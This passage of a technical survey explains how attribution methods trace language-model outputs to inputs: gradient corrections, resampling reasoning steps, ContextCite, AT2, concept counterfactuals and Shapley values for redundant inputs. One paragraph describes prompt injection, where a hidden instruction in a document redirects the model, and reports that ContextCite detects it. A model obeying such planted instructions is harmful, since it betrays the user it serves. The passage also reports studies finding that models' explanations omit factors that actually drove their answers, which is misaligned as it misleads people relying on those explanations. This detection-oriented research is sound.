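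Integrated gradients fails badly on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its comprehensiveness is between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets, which means the output fell very little on average when the tokens it ranked highest were removed. In the removal test by Liu and colleagues, integrated gradients tied with input × gradient on the same model, so the model alone can't explain the failure. The two tests used different tasks, different replacement embeddings and possibly different baselines, and integrated gradients seems to be sensitive to at least one of these.

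The design of the comparison slightly favours GIM. The test replaces tokens with the same space embedding that GIM uses in its scores, while gradient × input and AttnLRP implicitly compare with zero. Edin and colleagues also chose the temperature of 2 using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets. They name Ali and colleagues' method as a competitor but omit it from their results table.

They also tested which corrections matter, by removing each one from GIM and by adding each one to the uncorrected gradient. Together these experiments cover every combination of corrections. The averages below are over five models and six datasets.

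| Corrections in the backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Temperature | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Frozen normalization | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Halved products | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Temperature and frozen normalization | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Temperature and halved products | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Frozen normalization and halved products | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.29 |

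Frozen normalization and halved products account for nearly all of the improvement, and they work much better together than separately. The temperature, which is Edin and colleagues' main new idea, raises comprehensiveness by only 0.01 and lowers sufficiency by 0.03, although they conclude that each correction contributes meaningfully. AttnLRP already includes the two corrections that matter most, which probably explains why it does about as well as GIM. Self-repair may be common inside attention heads and still have little effect on token rankings, because a token also gets credit through its value, which doesn't pass through the softmax.

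### Joint or single effects

Edin and colleagues argue that whether a gradient should estimate the joint effect of changing several attention scores depends on the change you have in mind. Suppose a head reads a country's name from two positions. If both positions got the name from the same earlier word, replacing that word changes both, so the gradient should estimate the joint effect. If each position got it from a different word, replacing one word leaves the other position unchanged, so the output hardly changes and the small ordinary gradient is correct.

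Which case applies depends on the routes that information takes through the network, and the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and leave a better one to future work.

Evidence from You and colleagues suggests that single and joint effects differ. They computed the leave-one-out effect of each token in BERT and correlated it with scores from several methods. On the short film reviews of SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On the longer reviews of IMDB, CP-LRP and AttnLRP were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Treating attention weights as constants therefore improved the match with single effects on SST but made little difference on IMDB. The gain on SST came mostly from the middle and later layers.

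They also ran a removal test like that of Achtibat and colleagues, scoring each method by the difference between the two removal orders. On IMDB, the true leave-one-out effects scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. Leave-one-out effects measure single removals perfectly by definition, but ranking tokens by them was much worse at identifying which tokens to remove together. On SST the three scores were close, at 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79 respectively. BERT is smaller and older than the models that Edin and colleagues tested, and it isn't a decoder, so these results may not hold for models like those.

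Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also measure the effect of removing many tokens together, so GIM's good results on them show that it estimates that kind of joint effect well. Removing a single token with a high GIM score may still leave the output unchanged.

### Freezing every nonlinear term

GIM and AttnLRP freeze some parts of the network and differentiate the rest. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes enough to make the whole network linear. Many open models use operations of the form $A(x)\,x$, where the factor $A(x)$ depends on the input and multiplies it. In normalization, $A(x)$ is one divided by $\sigma$. In attention it consists of the attention weights, which multiply the values. Golden computes each $A(x)$ for the actual prompt, holds it fixed, and differentiates what remains. The result is one matrix $J_i^+$ per token, called the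 detached Jacobian, and together the matrices reproduce the model's output vector:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

| Operation | GIM | AttnLRP | Golden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax in attention | derivative at temperature 2 | ordinary derivative | constant |
| Normalization factor | constant | constant | constant |
| Product of two quantities | gradient halved | relevance split equally | one factor constant |
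| Activation function | ordinary derivative | relevance passes through unchanged | nonlinear factor constant |

Golden checked the equation on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The relative error was below $10^{-13}$, which is close to the computer's rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

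The terms $J_i^+ x_i$ divide the whole output among the tokens, with zero as the baseline. The method guarantees that they add up to the output. For example, take the activation function $f(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at that value gives the linear map $0.881x$, which must also return 1.762 at $x = 2$ because the multiplication is the same. Checking that the outputs match therefore shows that the code works, but it doesn't test the map's predictions for any other input.

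At $x = 2.1$ the true output is 1.871. The ordinary gradient at $x = 2$ predicts 1.871, while the frozen map gives 1.850. At $x = -2$ the true output is −0.24, but the frozen map gives −1.76. The frozen map reproduces the output at $x = 2$ but is wrong about how the output changes with the input. The ordinary gradient correctly describes the response to small changes, although multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output.

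Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian holds only at the prompt for which it was computed, and that it would be extremely different even a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always real words, never the vectors in between. But replacing one word with another also moves the input to a distant vector. If you replace "Marin" with another place in his prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" and keep the old matrices, you assume that every head attends to the new word exactly as it did to "Marin", and that every gate and normalization factor stays the same. In the real model all of these can change, so you need to run the model again to compute new matrices for the new prompt.

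## Measuring influence by changing the input

Perturbation methods run the model again on a changed input, so they don't need to approximate it. The hard part is choosing which changed input to compare with the original. Removing "France" from a prompt can mean deleting the word, blanking out its embedding or naming another country instead, and each can have a different effect.

### What to change, and what to put in its place

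The part you change can be a token, a sentence, a document or a concept. A concept such as a person's gender often appears in several words, so deleting one "he" out of five may not change the output even if gender strongly influences it. Changing larger parts takes fewer runs of the model and usually leaves more natural text, but a single score for a paragraph doesn't show which of its words mattered.

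Deleting a token moves every later token one position earlier. Replacing it with zeros, padding or a mask token keeps the later tokens in place but introduces an artificial vector. You can also leave the token in and stop other positions from attending to it. Replacing it with a plausible substitute, such as another country's name, keeps the sentence fluent but adds new information. To change a concept rather than a single token, you usually have to rewrite the text.

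Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example in which two replacements lead to different conclusions. A rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. When asked "Who is generally incompetent?", GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always chose "undetermined" from the possible answers.

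When the researchers removed all information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. This suggests that mentioning wealth makes the models more cautious, perhaps because their safety training discourages judgements about social groups. When they instead swapped the two men's wealth, so that the man who asked for help was now rich, both GPT models became more likely to choose him. For GPT-3.5, the probability more than doubled. Claude's answers stayed the same in both cases.

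Removal therefore measures the effect of mentioning wealth at all, and swapping measures the effect of which man has it. Both were needed to find the models' caution, which only removal revealed, and their bias against the rich man, which only swapping revealed.

Sometimes only one kind of change makes sense. For questions from medical licensing exams, Matton and colleagues removed facts about the patient but didn't alter them, because it is hard to know what a slightly different test result should imply.

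### What to measure

The simplest measure is the change in the log-probability of one word. It has a sign, so it shows whether the change made the word more or less likely, but it ignores how the probabilities of other words move. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.4 and "the" 0.1. After the change, "Paris" still has 0.5, but "a" has 0.1 and "the" has 0.4. The log-probability of "Paris" hasn't moved, while the KL divergence between the two distributions is

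$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.42.$$

The KL divergence captures any change in the distribution, but it doesn't show which words became more likely. Both measures need only one run of the model on each prompt. To measure how a complete answer changes, you have to choose whether to keep the original answer fixed or let the model write a new one.

### Fixed and fresh responses

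Let $R$ be the model's response to the original prompt $X$, and $X'$ the changed prompt. Holding the response fixed means measuring how much less likely $R$ becomes:

$$\log p(R \mid X) - \log p(R \mid X') = \sum_i \big[\log p(r_i \mid X, r_{<i}) - \log p(r_i \mid X', r_{<i})\big].$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response, and $r_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The model doesn't generate anything, so there is no sampling noise, and a single run on $X'$ gives every term.

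This measure captures only the prompt's direct support for each word, with the earlier words of the response held fixed. Suppose the response is "The capital of France is Paris". If you delete "France" from the prompt, "France" becomes much less likely in the response, but the probability of "Paris" hardly changes, because "France" still appears earlier in the response. So "Paris" can get a low score even if the prompt's "France" influenced it indirectly, through the response.

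A fixed response can also become much less likely even if the model would still give the same answer in slightly different words. If each token of a 50-token response becomes 1.4 percent less likely, the probability of the whole response halves.

Letting the model generate a new response to the changed input measures the change's total effect on the output, including effects that pass through words the model generated earlier in the response. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, 30 percent of the time. The model's explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

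This effect could easily disappear if the response is held fixed. If the response begins by praising the younger applicant's problem-solving skills, the final choice mostly follows from that praise, regardless of the gender the prompt now gives the applicant.

The disadvantage of fresh answers is noise. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error of the 44-point fall is about 6 points, so the result is clear. With 50 answers, which Matton and colleagues used in their main experiments, the standard error can be as large as 10 points. They reduced the noise with a statistical model that combines evidence from all the questions in a dataset. The model assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, though possibly in opposite directions. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls an unusually large or small effect towards those of similar concepts.

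### Resampling a step of reasoning

Generating fresh responses matters most when a model reasons at length before answering, because an early sentence can then change everything that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

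To score a sentence $S_i$, they kept everything before it and let the model continue 100 times from that point. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$ and ends in an answer $A'$. Another 100 continuations start just after $S_i$ and end in answers $A$. The score, called counterfactual importance, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big],$$

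where $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that they count only replacements that differ in meaning from the original. Suppose 80 percent of the continuations after $S_i$ reach the answer 19 and the rest reach 20. If only 30 percent reach 19 when a different sentence takes its place, the score is about 0.58.

The filter matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. If 90 of the 100 replacements mean the same as the original, the two sets of answers will look alike even when the sentence is crucial. But removing those 90 leaves only ten continuations, which makes the estimate much noisier. The filter also depends on an automatic measure of similarity, and its cutoff is the median over all pairs of sentences.

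Bogdan and colleagues compared this score with an older one, which interrupts the model before and after each sentence, makes it give a final answer without further reasoning, and measures how much the answers shift. Calculations had the largest effects when answers were forced, while sentences that made plans or expressed doubt about earlier steps had the largest effects under resampling. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but its result is often inevitable once the model has decided to do it, so resampling gives more credit to the decision.

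In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first took a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. Continuations that included this sentence were far more likely to end in the right answer. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

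A third method keeps the written reasoning fixed and stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence. The effect on a later sentence is the average change in its next-token distributions, measured on a logarithmic scale. This method isolates direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given the noise and the fact that the methods measure different quantities, but it is too low to use one method as a substitute for the other.

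### The cost of running the model again

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ forward passes, one for the original and one for each shortened prompt, so a 20-token prompt needs 21. Exact Shapley values generally require measuring every combination of present and absent tokens, which takes $2^n$ passes, or 1,048,576 for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues measured a time of 0.069 seconds for one example on a small model. If each pass took that long, leave-one-out would take about 1.5 seconds and the full set of combinations about 20 hours.

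Generating fresh responses takes even more compute, because the model has to produce them token by token. Resampling 100 times at every sentence of a 144-sentence solution requires about 14,400 continuations. The solutions averaged 4,208 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that long, scoring one solution means generating about 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues reduced the total by leaving out sentences after the model had settled on an answer.

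If you keep the response fixed, each run on a changed prompt gives the probability of every sentence in it, so you can use the same runs to explain all of them. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each sentence.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer runs than leave-one-out to trace a sentence in a response to the sentences in a supplied text, such as a news article, that caused the model to write it. The researchers found that few sentences are usually relevant, even in a long text. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two.

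Their method deletes a random subset of the text, keeping each sentence with probability ½, and computes the probability $p$ of the original response. It repeats this with a new subset each time. Run $j$ gives a list $v_j$ of ones and zeros, which marks the sentences that stayed and those that went, and a value $y_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}$. The logarithm is useful because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, whereas the predictions of a linear model can. The method then chooses a constant $b$ and one weight per sentence to minimise

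$$\sum_j \big(y_j - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The first sum measures how badly the linear model predicts the runs. The second penalises large weights and makes many of them exactly zero, a technique called LASSO. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

If a text has two sentences and $y$ is 5 with both, 1 without the first, 3 without the second and −1 without either, then weights of 4 and 2 with a constant of −1 reproduce all four values, ignoring the penalty. In a real example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs, but 32 were enough. The penalty was needed because 32 equations alone cannot determine 98 weights and a constant. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of deleting both was almost the sum of their separate effects.

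Adding up the separate effects of inputs won't always give their combined effect accurately. Bau Lab warns that transformers can't represent purely additive functions, which casts doubt on methods such as LIME that assume additivity near the input. ContextCite makes a similar assumption, but you can check it for each prompt by testing how well the fitted model predicts the results of runs you left out of the fit.

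Leave-one-out measures a sentence's effect when all the others are present, while each weight estimates its effect when, on average, half of the others are missing. The two results can differ a lot when sentences repeat or depend on one another.

Cohen-Wang and Shah's team tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, using up to 1,000 examples from each. They deleted the one, three or five sentences that each method scored highest and measured the fall in the log-probability of the response. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, average attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. Leave-one-out always finds the single sentence whose deletion lowers the log-probability most, so ContextCite could beat it only when three or five sentences were deleted. As with LIME on ERASER, the test also favours a method that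 learns from deletions.

Prompt injection provides a stronger check because the researchers know what caused the response. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that the model follows it instead of the user's. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. But a successful injection largely determines the response, so it should be easier to find than one fact among many.

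### Predicting ablation effects from attention

ContextCite starts from scratch for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which instead learns a rule that works for new prompts. AT2 uses the attention weights that the model already computes. Averaging these weights over all attention heads had worked well for some models and badly for others, probably because heads do different jobs. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football match, one head attended to the distances of the field goals in the answer, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

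AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. The score of source $i$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ stay the same for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 needs only 1,024 coefficients for it.

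To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 forward passes in total. Each run used attention masks to hide about half of the tokens. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the actual probability of the response, on the same logarithmic scale that ContextCite uses.

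After training, AT2 needs no ablations for a new response. On an A100 graphics card, it took less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights.

| Method | Preparation | Cost for a new response and a text of 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset | none | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ forward passes |
| Leave-one-out | none | 99 forward passes |
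| ContextCite | none | 32 forward passes, or more for greater accuracy |
| Gradient norm | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| AT2 | about 64,000 forward passes | less than half the time of a forward pass |

The preparation pays for itself after about 2,000 responses, compared with running 32 ablations on each.

On tests like those for ContextCite, AT2 did about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each response using a substantial number of ablations, and better than gradient norms and average attention. It also worked when the sources were sentences in a reasoning model's written thoughts, and when the training examples came from a general dataset rather than the task being tested. Attention weights can therefore help predict ablation effects, provided that you learn which heads to use.

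AT2's scores are predictions, though, and they could be wrong, without any visible sign, for a prompt unlike the training examples. The method also uses only the response's direct attention to a source. If a model copies a name from one sentence to a later token and then retrieves it from there, AT2 may attribute the influence to that token instead of the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores against ablations, and you can do the same for a few prompts before relying on the scores.

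### Changing a concept

People who ask whether a hiring model uses gender usually care about the concept rather than which pronoun has the highest score. Concept-level methods compare the model's output on the original text with its output on a text in which the concept has a different value. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison a benchmark for explanation methods. According to *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), *CEBaB* paired restaurant reviews with versions that people had edited to change one of four concepts. It treated the difference between the model's two outputs as the concept's true effect, and many popular explanation methods estimated that effect no better than a simple baseline.

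Matton and colleagues automated the editing by having GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, suggest other values for them, and rewrite the question with one concept changed and everything else the same. They defined a concept's effect as the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions for the rewritten and original questions, averaged over the alternative values. They also recorded how often the model's explanations mentioned the concept.

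One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and denied being underweight. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, whose effect was only 0.07. This is evidence that explanations can leave out influential information, although Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's edits sometimes contained errors and that their method can't always separate correlated concepts.

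Keeping everything else the same also limits what the method measures. A person's gender can affect their education and work experience, which then appear in their CV. If you change only the pronouns, you measure the direct effect of gender on the model. To measure a total effect, you would also need to change the parts of the CV that would have been different.

LIBERTy measures total effects by generating texts from explicit rules. Toker and colleagues specified which concepts influence which others and by how much, with a random term for each concept. In the CV dataset, for example, gender influences an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then turns each set of concept values into a text of about 300 words. To create what they call a structural counterfactual, the researchers keep the same random terms, change one concept, recompute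 everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again.

The writing must not introduce other differences. If GPT-4o sampled its words at random, the second text might tell a different story, and the measured effect would combine the effects of the new concept value and the new story. Toker and colleagues therefore set the sampling temperature to zero, which they treat as making the output deterministic. This alone produces repetitive texts, so they also give GPT-4o a randomly chosen writer's background and text structure, which they keep the same for both versions.

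They used three datasets, on CVs, diseases and violence against nurses, to compare ways of estimating a concept's effect without access to the counterfactual. A matching method looks for a similar text that already has the desired concept value and compares the model's outputs on the two. Another approach has a language model edit the original text. The table gives each method's error and how often it correctly orders the effects of two changes, averaged over five models.

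| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Texts edited by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Edited texts had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people had also created CEBaB's correct answers by editing, which favored methods that edit as people do. Here, the edited texts rank the effects about as well as random guessing. The researchers had told the editing model to let the concept's consequences change, but it had to guess what those consequences were, and its guesses didn't match the dataset's rules.

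This limits what the result shows about editing in general. A model's responses to two texts are facts about the model, but which second text counts as "the same applicant with a different gender" depends on rules that Toker and colleagues invented. Someone checking for direct discrimination might reasonably prefer the minimal edit.

The best matching method also has a smaller advantage for GPT-4o, which was not trained on these datasets. The method's error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for matching by predicted concepts. For DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task, the errors were 0.16 and 0.34.

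Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to study the models themselves, and report that GPT-4o was less sensitive than the trained models to race, gender and age. They suggest that its developers deliberately reduced this sensitivity. The evidence for this is mixed. In the violence dataset, changing a nurse's race moved GPT-4o's predictions more than those of any other model. GPT-4o also responded least to general weakness, a medical symptom, so its low sensitivity wasn't specific to demographic concepts. The trained models had learned from data in which these concepts mattered, which could explain much of the difference.

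### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to perturbation methods is that the changed input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The leave-one-out effect of "France", for instance, combines the effect of removing the country's name with the effect of making the sentence ungrammatical. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this problem.

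The model's response to broken text can make up a large part of the score. In one removal test by Liu and colleagues, replacing random tokens with padding lowered Gemma-3 1B's log-probability for the correct word by more than three-quarters as much as replacing the highest-scored tokens did. Replacing random tokens also removes some useful information, but the small difference suggests that much of the drop came from the damage itself. Benchmarks that test scores by removing tokens have the same problem.

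Words differ in how much damage their removal does to a sentence, so subtracting the effect of removing an unimportant word does not reliably correct for that damage. "The very old capital" is still good English without "very", but "The capital of France" becomes ungrammatical without "of". A method based on deletion can therefore give grammatical words high scores that have little to do with their meaning. Deleting whole sentences does less damage, but it can still leave a "she" that refers to nobody.

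One reply is to use plausible substitutes. According to Bau Lab, ReAGent replaces each token with alternatives that a masked language model might propose, so that the changed text still looks natural. If $q$ is the distribution of substitutes given the rest of the prompt, $x_{-i}$, then a score of this kind is

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x_{-i})}\big[f(x_{-i}, x'_i)\big],$$

where $f$ is the probability of the model's original prediction.

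This score can be low even for a word the model relies on, because it measures only what the word adds to the rest of the prompt. That may be very little if the rest of the prompt makes the word easy to predict. Suppose the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the masked model suggests "France" 95 percent of the time. If replacing "France" with other countries lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.6, the average fall is only 0.03.

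Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method addresses both problems. The model generates the replacement sentences, so they are the kind of text it normally produces, and the filter discards those that merely repeat the original. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their other method, which blocks attention to a sentence, puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. But resampling works this well only for text the model wrote, so replacing parts of a user's prompt requires another source of substitutes.

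A different reply is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Steerling-8B, the diffusion model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, learns from texts with few gaps and texts with many, because its training masks each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1. The paper reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so a model trained this way can still be useful. The approach can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

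Masking has the same weakness as plausible substitutes. A model that has learned to fill gaps well treats a mask as an unknown word, not an absent one. Its prediction is roughly an average over the words that could fill the gap, weighted by their probability. This is the same average as in the formula above, obtained in one run instead of many, so a masked "France" near the Eiffel Tower would still score close to zero.

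## Redundant inputs, and how credit is divided among them

Even a natural replacement for a word can hide its influence if another part of the prompt does the same job, as with "France" and the Eiffel Tower. The simplest example of this redundancy is a function of two inputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1),$$

with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The sum is 2, so the output is 1, and small changes leave it there. Both gradients are therefore 0. Removing either input leaves a sum of 1, so both leave-one-out effects are also 0. Yet removing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0.

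Integrated gradients instead gives each input a score of ½. On the straight path from the baseline, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and their sum is $2\alpha$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. Each input's score is this average multiplied by its change from the baseline, which is 1.

The Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order in which you could add the inputs. Whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ you add first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each again scores ½.

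Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide credit differently among redundant inputs. The function $\min(2x_1 + x_2, 1)$ has the same output as $f$ whenever each input is 0 or 1, so its Shapley values are also ½ and ½. But along the straight path its output reaches 1 at $\alpha = ⅓$, so integrated gradients gives ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$. The results differ because integrated gradients depends on how the function behaves when inputs are partly present, which never happens in a real prompt, while Shapley values depend only on its output when each input is fully present or absent.

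### A fact stated twice

Suppose a prompt contains an email and a calendar note that both say a meeting is on Tuesday, and then asks for the day. The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.96 with both documents, 0.94 with only one of them and 0.10 with neither. Each document has a leave-one-out effect of only 0.02, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.86. Each document's Shapley value is 0.43, the average of its effect when added first (0.84) and when added second (0.02). Saturation and the cancellation in attention can make the gradients very small here, though in a real model they are unlikely to be exactly zero.

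An input can influence the output even when deleting it has little effect. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to decide whether a passage supports an answer or the answer comes from the model's own knowledge. If no passage has a positive score, the rule attributes everything to the model's own knowledge. For $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, both scores are exactly 0, so the rule would attribute the output to the model's own knowledge even though it came entirely from the prompt.

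An input can also be redundant because the model has already memorized the information in it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores can show that a claim originated from a supplied passage. It used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out scores reached only 0.541 to 0.667 on six models. On the model with the lowest result, ContextCite did slightly worse, at 0.507, even with 64 ablations per claim. Removing all the passages at once worked better, at 0.619 to 0.751. Doing so eliminates duplicates in the prompt, but the model may still know the answer from memory.

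Some benchmarks leave out many of the cases where redundancy matters. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that masks each part of a page, picks the part whose removal most disturbs the answer, and discards ambiguous cases. The benchmark had kept 78 of 115 questions about facts that appeared once, but only 11 of 30 about facts that appeared more than once. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark while handling redundancy badly.

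### Neither, either or half each

In Judea Pearl's firing squad example, two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under a common test for causation, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Neither shot passes this test, even though the shots killed the prisoner. One solution in Pearl's tradition is to test each shot while supposing that the other soldier held fire, in which case each shot makes a difference.

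In Pearl's full story, a captain orders both soldiers to fire, so stopping the captain would save the prisoner. In the prompt, the fact about the meeting corresponds to the captain. Changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in both documents should change the answer, which would show that the model uses the fact even if neither document is necessary on its own.

Each way of scoring the documents corresponds to a different statement about them. Leave-one-out scores of zero mean that neither document was necessary, given that the other was there. To find out whether either was sufficient, you have to add each one to a prompt that contains neither. "Half each" is a way of dividing the total. With only two inputs, it is simply the average of the leave-one-out effect and the effect of the input alone, and this average hides a lot:

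| Function, with both inputs at 1 | Leave-one-out effect of each | Effect of each alone | Shapley value of each | Joint effect minus the two effects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$: either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$: effects add up | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| $x_1 x_2$: both are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

All three functions have the same Shapley values, although deleting one input has no effect in the first case and removes the whole output in the last.

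None of these answers is wrong, because "which document caused the answer?" is too vague to have a single right one. If you want to shorten the prompt, you need the leave-one-out effect, recomputed after each deletion. If you suspect that a document could have misled the model by itself, you need its effect without the other documents. You need a rule such as "half each" only if you have to divide a fixed amount of credit or money, and your choice of rule then depends partly on what you consider fair.

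For most questions about a model's behaviour, it is better to report each document's leave-one-out effect and its effect alone separately. With $n$ documents, this takes $2n + 2$ runs. Both effects can still be zero for a document that influences the output. For example, if the output is 1 when at least two of three documents are present and 0 otherwise, each document has no effect alone and no leave-one-out effect, but its Shapley value is ⅓.

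Two inputs can contain the same information without being interchangeable for the model. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested sufficiency in ten models that read both text and images by checking whether each input alone reproduced the answer the model gave with both. In two of the tasks, the text and the image represented the same mathematical problem. Either input alone reproduced the joint answer in 80.9 percent of cases on one task, but in only 54.6 percent on the other, which involved flows through a network.

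The models overestimated this interchangeability, reporting it in 92.6 and 88.3 percent of cases. The true rates may be even lower than the measured ones, because the test doesn't check what answer the model gives with neither input. If a model always gave the same answer, the test would count either input as sufficient.

### Shapley values and the choice of units

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the $n$ units of a prompt, such as words or documents. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the units in the set $S$ are present, the value of unit $i$ is

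$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all units. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. When the output depends only on which units are present, this is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity, which are also axioms of integrated gradients.

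You can avoid running all $2^n$ combinations by sampling orders at random. With 20 units, 100 random orders take at most 1,902 runs. For the function $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, the standard error of each input's estimated credit after 100 orders is 0.05. But with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 100 orders would take almost 100,000 runs, many of them on text with most of the words missing.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for documents that a search system supplies to a model, which it says is feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of the method assumes that the documents are independent. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since documents found for the same question tend to overlap.

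The result also depends on how you group the tokens. Suppose the email states the day of the meeting in two sentences, the calendar note states it in one, and any one of these sentences is enough. Each document gets ½ if documents are the units, but if sentences are the units, each sentence gets ⅓ and the email's total rises to ⅔.

Using smaller units can also reduce a document's share. Suppose the email needs two words to convey the fact and the note needs only one. With words as units, the note's word makes the difference unless both of the email's words come before it, which happens in a third of the orders. The note's word therefore gets ⅔ of the credit, and the email's two words get ⅙ each.

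If you group both documents into one unit, that unit gets the whole effect, and even leave-one-out will detect it. This works well when you know where the copies are. Grouping is harder when one document paraphrases another or only implies the same fact, and impossible when the duplicate is in the model's memory.

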